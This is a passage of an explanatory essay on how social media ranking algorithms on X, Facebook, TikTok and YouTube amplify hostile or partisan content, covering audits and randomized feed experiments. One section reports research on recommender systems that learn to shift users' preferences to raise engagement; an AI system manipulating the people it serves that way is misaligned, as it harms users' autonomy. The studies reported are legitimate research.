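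The best support for the reply explanation comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He said that X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August code shows a smaller change, because it adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier gave no data for the drop, but he had little reason to invent the original problem.

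### Why reactions are a poor guide to what people want

A company that ranks by engagement treats reactions as evidence of what its users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how this inference can fail. In the model, a user has an impulsive side, which keeps scrolling whenever a post tempts it, and a deliberate side, which considers whether the time is well spent.

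In a simplified version, the user impulsively goes on to another post with probability q after each one, so she sees 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts on average. If each post is worth v to her deliberate side and takes time worth c, the whole session is worth (v − c) ÷ (1 − q).

Now the company makes its posts more tempting, which raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 and the average session from 2 posts to 10. If c is 2, the session's value to her rises from 2 to 10 when v is 3, but falls from −2 to −10 when v is 1. Engagement rises fivefold in both cases, so the company cannot tell from that figure whether it has helped or harmed her. It may find out later, because in the model her deliberate side can decide not to open the app at all.

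The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers have to ask people what they want and compare the answers with what they choose. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an experiment in which some people received recommendations based on what they actually wanted to read, and others received recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. The first group was more likely to choose the recommended items and enjoyed them more, but felt that their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a similar gap on Twitter, where users were less likely to prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected.

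Ranking posts by users' stated preferences can produce a very different feed from ranking by engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set how much each of Schwartz's values should count and re-ranked their X feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's (average correlation 0.06). Some of this difference is expected, because a ranking by values alone ignores whether a post is recent, funny or about a topic the user follows. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed built on their values, not whether they would want to use it every day.

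Brady, Jackson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* that people are drawn to hostile content because humans evolved to pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral or emotional, or that concerns their own group. In a small community, this helped people learn whom to trust and which threats to take seriously. A feed trained on what holds people's attention will supply far more of this information than a small community could, and some of it will be exaggerated or unrepresentative. There is good evidence that moral and emotional posts attract attention. The evolutionary explanation is harder to test, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

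### How politicians and other users adapt

Ranking also changes what people write. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, its points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. Arguments also produce long comments, so this system could reward them, although Facebook presented the change as a way to make people's time on the site better.

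In one of the documents, Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed the change to the new ranking. This is the clearest sign that political professionals noticed the incentive and responded to it. But it is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has an obvious motive to blame Facebook for the party's own attacks.

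Ordinary users respond to rewards as well. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those who received more likes and retweets than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. In experiments with 240 participants, the researchers controlled the feedback, and people learned to post more outrage when it earned approval. These experiments make it unlikely that outraged people simply happened to be popular. However, they tested the effect of other users' approval, which a ranking system influences only indirectly, by deciding how many people see a post and who they are.

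This kind of adaptation makes the effect of ranking hard to measure. A politician who learns to insult opponents because insults spread will post the same insults to followers who use a chronological feed. An audit that compares engagement-ranked and chronological feeds would miss part of the harm, because the ranking has already changed the posts in both.

### Could a feed gain by changing its users?

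A recommender system can learn to exploit users' existing preferences. Some computer scientists worry that it could also raise engagement by changing those preferences, for instance by turning a casual reader into an angry partisan who reacts to more posts.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examined when a learning system has an incentive to change its users' preferences. A model trained only to predict a user's next reaction has no incentive to change what she will like next month, because training does not reward it for later results. But if engineers run several versions of the system side by side and keep whichever performs best over time, they will tend to keep versions that happen to make users more responsive, even though no engineer intended that effect. In the paper's simulations, this kind of selection was enough to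 make a system change its simulated users.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders to maximise engagement over many steps and found that these systems shifted the preferences of simulated users. When the researchers penalised shifts outside a range they had defined as safe, the systems avoided those shifts and still produced engagement. On a real platform, it is difficult to decide which changes are safe, because people's interests also change for good reasons.

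X's published formula fits the simpler case, in which a model predicts a user's immediate reactions to each post. But companies choose between versions of their feeds by testing them on large groups of users, which resembles the selection that Krueger and colleagues describe. No one knows whether this has ever made a real feed more polarising. Researchers would need to compare users' preferences under different versions over months or years to find out, and only the companies could easily do that.

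*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulated how recommendations could divide a network of 500 users who followed each other, reposted and updated their opinions. When the system recommended posts close to a user's current opinion, the network tended to split into like-minded clusters before opinions moved apart. When it recommended posts from users with similar connections, opinions tended to diverge first. The simulated users learned only from posts near their own view and never got angry or replied to an opponent, so the model shows how a feed might isolate people but cannot explain why hostile posts do well.

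### When engagement and hostility come apart

Much of the hostility in a feed comes from accounts that users chose to follow. Someone who follows forty combative partisans will see insults however the posts are ranked. But those choices do not excuse the ranking, because Epstein and colleagues found that the accounts people follow broadly match their values, and the mismatch appeared when X selected from those accounts' posts.

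Platforms also have reason to look beyond immediate reactions, because they earn more from a user who stays for years than from one who gets angry and soon deletes the app. In *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop of industry and academic experts and on public evidence. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps more users coming back, but also that companies could improve on it by adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts. X's feed has a place for a survey at the twelfth slot, according to JOPR.

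Retention is a better target than replies if people eventually leave a feed that makes them miserable. But some people stay because their friends or professional contacts are there. A company that optimises for retention would have no commercial reason to make the feed less unpleasant for those users, and their annoyance would not appear in its figures.

A platform can sometimes reduce hostility without losing engagement. Facebook at first gave the "angry" emoji five times the weight of a like, then cut that weight to zero in 2020. According to internal documents that *The Washington Post* reported in 2021, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The experiment in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) reduced partisan animosity by moving antidemocratic posts down a feed,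 with no significant change in the time people spent on the feed.

These results seem to conflict with those of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who found that hiding toxic content reduced engagement, but the interventions were different. Their extension removed posts and comments from people's own feeds for six weeks without replacing them. Facebook changed one weight among many, and its system could show people other posts they liked instead. Participants in the 2023 experiment spent only about five minutes on the feed, too short a time to learn whether they would have come back the next day.

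## How can outsiders find out what a feed amplifies?

Published weights show which reactions a company rewards, but not which posts appear in people's feeds. To learn that, outsiders have to measure amplification, which is how much more common a kind of content is in the feed than in a comparison set of posts. Researchers express it as the ratio of the content's share of the feed to its share of the comparison set, or as the difference between the two shares.

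### Amplified compared with what?

Suppose a user opens an app during a televised debate, and 4 of the first 20 posts in her feed (20 per cent) attack the other party. The table uses invented numbers to compare this feed with three others.

| Comparison | Hostile posts | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest 20 posts from accounts she follows | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.8 | −5 |
| Everything those accounts posted that week | 40 of 400 (10%) | 2 | +10 |
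| The 20 posts she says she most wants to see | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 | +15 |

In the first row the feed seems to reduce hostility, because the accounts she follows are posting more insults than usual during the debate. In the last row it quadruples hostility. All three results are correct. The first shows what would change if she switched to a chronological feed that evening, the second shows whether the ranking favours hostile posts over the week, and the third shows whether she sees more hostility than she wants.

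Posts by strangers complicate the comparison. If 12 of her 20 posts come from accounts she follows and only one of those 12 is hostile, the ranking has slightly reduced hostility among followed accounts, from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. The other three hostile posts come from accounts she doesn't follow. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that strangers wrote about 37 per cent of the tweets in their volunteers' timelines. They calculated amplification only for followed accounts because tweets by strangers had no comparable baseline.

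The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* warns against assuming that any baseline is neutral. A chronological feed, for instance, favours people who post a lot. In Bouchaud and colleagues' study, the most active tenth of the accounts that volunteers followed wrote more than half of the tweets. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* suggests a random selection of posts or an earlier version of the recommender as alternatives. These are biased too, so a claim about amplification means little without a stated baseline.

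Researchers also have to decide whether to measure a type of content by its share of the feed or by the total number of posts users see. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Twitter in which the ranking made mildly abusive tweets a smaller share of what users saw but raised the total number they saw. Both can happen if people scroll further through a ranked feed.

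In their own audit, accounts that mostly followed left-leaning users saw 14 links to unreliable websites among 13,120 ranked tweets, and 89 among 12,491 chronological ones. Ranking cut these links by more than four-fifths, but it cut links of all kinds even more, from 2,412 to 157. As a result, unreliable sites rose from about 4 per cent of links to about 9 per cent.

Results for parties can depend on whether researchers add up a party's reach or average the gains of its individual politicians, as Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* points out. For example, a party's leader might reach 90,000 people in a chronological feed while its nine other politicians reach 1,000 each. If the ranking doubles the leader's reach and doesn't change the others', the party's total reach rises by 91 per cent, but the average gain per politician is 10 per cent.

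### Collecting the posts

A scripted account lets researchers control what the platform knows about a user. They choose the account's age and location, have it follow people or watch videos to signal interests, and record what the platform shows it. If two accounts differ only in the videos they watched at the start, later differences between their feeds probably come from those videos or from chance. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 such accounts, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right.

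The weakness of automated accounts is that researchers invent their behaviour, whereas real people lose interest, follow relatives and watch videos on unrelated subjects such as football. An account that watches only far-right videos may show how the system treats an extreme user, but not whether any such user exists. Platforms also try to detect and suspend automated accounts, which can end a study early or leave gaps in its data.

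Browser extensions record the feeds of real users who agree to install them, so researchers don't have to simulate user behaviour. Researchers can then collect the posts from the accounts those users follow and work out which ones the ranking left out. However, volunteers may not be typical users, and a desktop extension misses what they see on their phones.

Bouchaud and colleagues used an extension to study French Twitter users in early 2023. They calculated amplification as follows:

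amplification = (share of toxic tweets displayed ÷ share of all tweets displayed − 1) × 100 per cent

If the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 tweets and the user's timeline displays 100, it displays 10 per cent of them. If 20 of the 1,000 are toxic and the timeline displays 3 of those, it displays 15 per cent of the toxic tweets. The amplification is then 50 per cent, because 15 is 50 per cent more than 10. The measured amplification of toxic tweets, meaning insults, threats and obscenities, was 48.7 per cent. Only 2.2 per cent of the published tweets were toxic, so the ranking added about one toxic tweet to every hundred displayed. The researchers recruited volunteers through newspapers, radio and online advertisements, and do not claim that these volunteers represent all Twitter users.

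People can also donate data. European privacy law entitles them to a copy of the records a company holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers. Such records, like data from commercial panels that track web browsing, can cover months of real use. But a list of the videos someone watched does not include the ones she was offered and ignored, so it can't show on its own what the system recommended.

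Platforms can run much larger experiments on their users than outsiders can, and can include people on phones. For years, Twitter withheld its ranking from a control group of nearly two million people. According to Duskin and colleagues, the company's researchers found that the ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news outlets overall. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment or choose which outcomes the company measures.

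### Labelling the posts

Someone must then decide which posts are political, which side they take and whether they are hostile. In some studies, the people whose feeds were recorded do this. They understand the jokes and can see the pictures, but a partisan may take fair criticism of her own party as an attack. Language models can label hundreds of thousands of posts using the same instructions, but they are often given only the text and have biases. To check a model, researchers label a sample by hand and count how often the model's labels match theirs.

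High accuracy can be misleading when hostile posts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are hostile, and a model flags 90 per cent of the hostile posts and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It classifies about 95 per cent of all posts correctly, but it flags 45 hostile posts and about 48 harmless ones, so more than half of the posts it flags are harmless.

Such errors also shrink the measured amplification. If 10 per cent of the posts in a ranked feed and 5 per cent of those in the comparison feed are hostile, the true ratio is 2. The same model would flag 13.5 and 9.25 per cent, a ratio of about 1.5. Errors that affect one party more than the other are worse, because they can create a partisan skew where none exists. Researchers should therefore report false alarms and missed posts separately, and for each party.

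### What Twitter's ranking amplified in 2023

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured both what Twitter showed people and how they reacted to it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

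Participants then saw these tweets, about twenty in total, in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also rated its ideological leaning, said whether the author expressed hostility towards the opposing side, and reported how the tweet made them feel about each side. Because each person judged both feeds, differences between people could not explain the results.

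The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They tested 26 outcomes and corrected for the risk that some would look significant by chance. The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
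| Distance of political tweets from the centre | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's out-party | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's feeling towards the out-party | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards the in-party | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking somewhat increased the share of political tweets that expressed hostility towards the other side, from 38 per cent in the chronological feed to 46 per cent in the ranked feed.

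Milli and colleagues found that the ranked feed made people feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the study measured. They had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because a company wants its users to come back. Tweets from the reader's out-party made up 16 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11 per cent in the chronological one.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, also labelled the tweets, and its labels showed the same pattern as the readers' labels. The readers' own partisanship is therefore unlikely to have produced the results about content. GPT-4's labels can't be used to check how the tweets made people feel, because only the readers could report that.

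The researchers built a third feed from each person's answers about what they wanted to see. They gave a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten tweets with the most points. This feed was less partisan and hostile than Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the out-party and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the out-party were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and readers' feelings about either party did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

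A feed based on stated preferences could therefore become an echo chamber, in which people mostly hear from their own side. Many tweets had the same score, and breaking these ties in favour of tweets without hostility seemed to help. The feed then contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side. Both versions had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. A system that could choose from all the tweets on the platform might find polite ones from the opposing party that people would like to read.

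The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only the top of the feed. It tested the ranking as it stood in February 2023, and X has since changed both its models and its weights. We therefore can't tell from the study's figures how much hostility the feed adds today, and the later audit by Epstein and colleagues did not measure this.

### Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections

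Unlike Milli and colleagues, who took people's follow lists as given, Duskin and colleagues varied them, which let them compare the effect of the ranking with the effect of whom an account follows. They set up 20 scripted accounts before the 2022 midterm elections. Each began by following one Democratic or Republican candidate for the Senate, then added up to a dozen accounts a day. Half followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted, and the other half followed accounts that Twitter suggested.

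Eighteen accounts produced complete data. Five ended up with mostly left-leaning networks, five with mostly right-leaning ones and eight with a mixture. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, each account recorded the first 50 tweets in its ranked and chronological feeds, 90,544 in total. The researchers scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right), based on whom that author retweeted.

The ranking moved the average author shown in the feed about 0.12 points to the right. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved it 1.54 points, roughly thirteen times as much. Tweets by politicians made up 2.9 per cent of the chronological feed and 5.4 per cent of the ranked one. For accounts with left-leaning networks, however, the ranking reduced the share of tweets about the election from 30.5 to 24.9 per cent.

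For accounts with right-leaning networks, at least one tweet about a false or unproven election rumour appeared in 28 per cent of ranked sessions, compared with 14 per cent of chronological ones. The labels recorded only whether a tweet was about a rumour, so these figures may include tweets that did not endorse one. The researchers found no clear effect for the other accounts.

The accounts never liked, shared or replied to anything. This isolates the effect of the follow network, but it also removes many of the signals that engagement-based ranking relies on. A user who regularly argued with politicians might have received a very different feed.

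### Two audits of TikTok

TikTok's main feed depends much less on whom a user follows, so researchers usually train scripted accounts by having them watch videos. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs in New York, Texas and Georgia over 27 weeks of the presidential campaign. Most accounts spent the first day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, and the next six days watching TikTok's recommendations. Some accounts in Georgia skipped the political videos.

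TikTok recommended more than 176,000 different videos. About 40,000 had transcripts, and three language models labelled these by majority vote. Three politics students checked a random sample of 500. Compared with Democratic accounts, Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content favouring their own side, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content favouring the other side.

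Most of that second gap came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos reached Democratic accounts at a rate of 14.2 per cent, while anti-Republican videos reached Republican accounts at 5.8 per cent. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9 and 2.3 per cent.

A skew between mirror-image accounts could arise simply because popular anti-Democratic videos were more plentiful. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on visible measures such as likes, comments and follower numbers. The real skew was considerably larger than these models predicted. But TikTok also has data on how long people watch each video, which outsiders can't see. The starting videos differed too. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators,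 and TikTok may treat the two audiences differently.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested whether TikTok gradually steers users towards divisive topics or towards one side of them. They ran 68 scripted accounts located in the United States, most in September 2025 and four in January 2026. Each account first searched for and watched 25 videos on one side of a topic, except the January accounts, which watched 25 on each side. After a day's wait, each account used the main feed for about an hour a day. The language model GPT-4.1 classified each video within seconds as matching the account's interests or not. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them.

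Thirty-two accounts started with a single divisive topic but also watched any cooking videos that appeared. There were eight accounts per topic, and over 15 days the feed treated the topics very differently:

| Starting topic | Videos on that topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds of accounts that had started with vaccines, climate change or a flat earth, but not the feeds of accounts that had started with politics. The political accounts mostly received videos from the side they had started with, and their feeds did not grow more one-sided over time. Another 32 accounts started with both cooking and a divisive topic, and cooking videos dominated their feeds from early on.

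The four accounts that started with both sides of US politics received far more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, so the left-leaning share of these videos rose from roughly 85 to 90 per cent. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events during the audit may explain part of the tilt. They did not know how many videos of each kind TikTok had available, so the result does not show how far the ranking amplified one side.

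The model's labels for 350 test videos matched the researchers' in 95 to 98 per cent of cases for topic and 90 to 100 per cent for stance. But the researchers found these videos through simple searches such as "proof earth is flat", so videos in an ordinary feed may be harder to classify.

The two audits found opposite partisan skews, but they covered different years and trained their accounts differently. In both, content critical of the party that held the White House had the advantage. Perhaps attacks on the party in power are more common or more popular, though neither study tested this. Either way, a skew found in one year can't be treated as a permanent feature of TikTok.

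### Separating the viewer's choices from YouTube's

Someone who watches a far-right video that YouTube recommended might have looked for it anyway. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the recommender's effect from viewers' own preferences by giving scripted accounts the viewing histories of real people. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the market research company Nielsen had recorded.

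For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. The researchers did this with 125 viewing histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare in the population.

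The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the accounts that followed the real person's viewing. After adjusting for earlier viewing, the gap was 0.029 points for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a partisanship scale where videos' scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and widened with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. For the heaviest far-right viewers, YouTube recommended milder videos than the ones they went on to watch.

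In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching the videos a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

These results are strong evidence that YouTube was not pushing passive viewers towards extremes in early 2023, when the researchers ran the tests. The tests did not cover viewing on phones or the system before 2019, when YouTube changed it to recommend less borderline content. The scripted accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers gave every video from a channel the same partisan score.

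The comparison is also limited because the real people used YouTube with recommendations switched on, and YouTube had probably suggested some of the videos they watched. The experiment therefore compares a person who picks from the recommendations with an account that has no preferences. It can't show what the person would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

### From exposure to belief

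An audit that uses scripted accounts cannot measure changes in people's opinions, and Ibrahim and colleagues say explicitly that they did not measure affective polarisation. They also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. This is consistent with the audit, but people cannot reliably recall a year's worth of videos, and the survey did not test whether the videos had changed anyone's views.

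Milli and colleagues came closer by asking people how each political tweet made them feel about the other side. But someone who has just read an insult may report feeling worse about its target and forget about it within hours. The question also made people think about tweets they might have scrolled past. And because people reported the change after each tweet, their answers could not show whether the effects of a hundred such tweets add up or whether people get used to them.

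For the same reason, their 0.17 SD can't be compared with the 0.027 SD by which Stray and colleagues reduced polarisation. The first is relative to the spread of momentary reactions to tweets and the second to the spread of people's general attitudes towards the parties, so Twitter's ranking did not necessarily have six times the effect.

To measure a lasting change, researchers have to alter what people see and then ask them about the parties, without tying the questions to particular posts. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) did this on a small scale. Participants chose up to five political videos from real YouTube recommendations that the researchers had rearranged. In one version, most of the options at each step shared the viewpoint of the last video, and in the other the options were evenly balanced. This had only limited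 effects on political attitudes. A single session is very short compared with years of daily use, but the result shows that a clear difference in recommendations need not produce a similar difference in what people think.

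## Does switching the ranking algorithm on or off change people's politics?

Researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen users of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and of X in 2023, and surveyed them about politics. None of the experiments found a significant change in affective polarisation, but the one on X did change people's views on issues in the news.

### Three experiments on Facebook and Instagram

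Before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook's owner, Meta, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

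Three of the experiments changed people's feeds from 24 September to 23 December. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. Like-minded sources were friends, groups and Pages that Facebook's software predicted would share the user's politics.

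| Facebook feed | Posts from like-minded sources (%) | Posts from sources on the other side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7 | 20.7 |
| Chronological | 48.1 | 18.7 |
| No reshared posts | 51.1 | 19.7 |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2 | 27.9 |

The chronological feed also cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time there than the average American user, compared with 37 per cent more for those with the chronological feed. On Facebook, the chronological feed almost halved the share of uncivil posts but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

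Removing reshared posts greatly reduced the amount of political news participants saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, and left them knowing less about the news. Participants who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources reacted more often to the ones they still saw.

None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarisation, and each estimate was below 0.03 SD. Iyer reports that removing reshared posts also had no detectable effect on how polarised people thought the country was or on their support for political violence. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect on any of the eight political outcomes they tested. Their largest estimate, 0.056 SD, suggested that people who saw less from like-minded sources voted and judged candidates slightly more in line with their ideology, whereas a theory of echo chambers would predict the opposite.

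These results are precise enough to rule out a large effect within three months, but not a small effect that builds up over years. An effect of 0.03 SD would be about the size of the one Stray and colleagues achieved by re-ranking feeds, which equalled two and a half years of the American trend.

The changes were also smaller than they sound. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, the average participant saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources instead of 143. But only about 7 per cent of what a typical Facebook user sees is about politics. If the same share of the missing posts was political, the average participant saw three or four fewer political posts a day from like-minded sources. Participants could still get political news from television, other websites and friends.

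The participants' friends also kept the usual ranking. It could still influence what those friends read and reshared, and their posts then appeared in the participants' chronological feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out that the experiment also could not capture any effect of ranking on what people choose to write.

### Did Meta's emergency measures distort the results?

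Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, even though the changes altered the ranked feed during the experiment. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

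Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a separate Meta dataset of links viewed on Facebook. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures could explain nearly half of that gap. If the share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, without them it would have been about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22 per cent instead of 41.

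The true figure could be quite different. The experiment began almost six weeks before the drop, and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. Meta has not disclosed when most of the changes began or exactly what they did.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a comparison with a different ranking system might have produced different results. That general caution is fair, but readers would not have learned from it that the ranking changed during the study. The objection is strongest for the finding about untrustworthy content and weaker for the one about affective polarisation, because Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes. Still, if the usual ranking makes people more hostile and the emergency version did so less, the experiment would have underestimated the harm.

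The other two experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because everyone in them kept a ranked feed and the emergency measures presumably applied to both groups. But both groups may have seen less inflammatory content than usual, so the experiments would have had less of it to remove.

### Switching the algorithm on

All three Meta experiments removed some or all of the ranking from the feeds of people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the opposite change. X lets users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They recruited active American users through the pollster YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. The surveys before and after were completed by 4,965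 people.

Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. About half of each group had to switch, and the rest kept their feed. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second. About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

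The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and did not switch.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X and engagement with it | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
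| All questions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. A smaller sample does not explain the lack of significant effects from turning it off, because the group that could do so was three times as large as the group that could turn it on.

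A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Some individual answers changed noticeably. For example, 25 per cent of people who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched were also more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

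The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm could push the two sides further apart on issues without making them like each other less.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both of a participant's feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts were more common in both feeds but differed less between them, at 32.0 and 33.0 per cent. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations accounted for 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27.3 per cent compared with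 21.5 per cent.

### Why turning it off may do nothing

Turning the algorithm off may have no effect even if turning it on did, because the changes it caused may last. Suppose a woman uses the chronological feed in January, switches to the algorithmic feed and switches back after March. The table uses invented numbers to show her feed, the activists she follows and her political views.

| Month | Feed | Activists she follows | Her views (0 = liberal, 100 = conservative) |
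|---|---|---|---|
| January | Chronological | 0 | 50 |
| March | Algorithmic | 5 | 55 |
| May | Chronological | 5 | 55 |

Suppose that by March the algorithm has shown a user posts by activists she had never heard of, and she has followed five of them. If a study turns the algorithm off in March, she will still see their posts in May because she still follows them, so the study would find no change in her views. A study that began in January and turned the algorithm on would find a 5-point shift.

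A study that began in March would also find no change if the algorithm had never affected her. A null result from turning the algorithm off can't, on its own, distinguish between these two cases.

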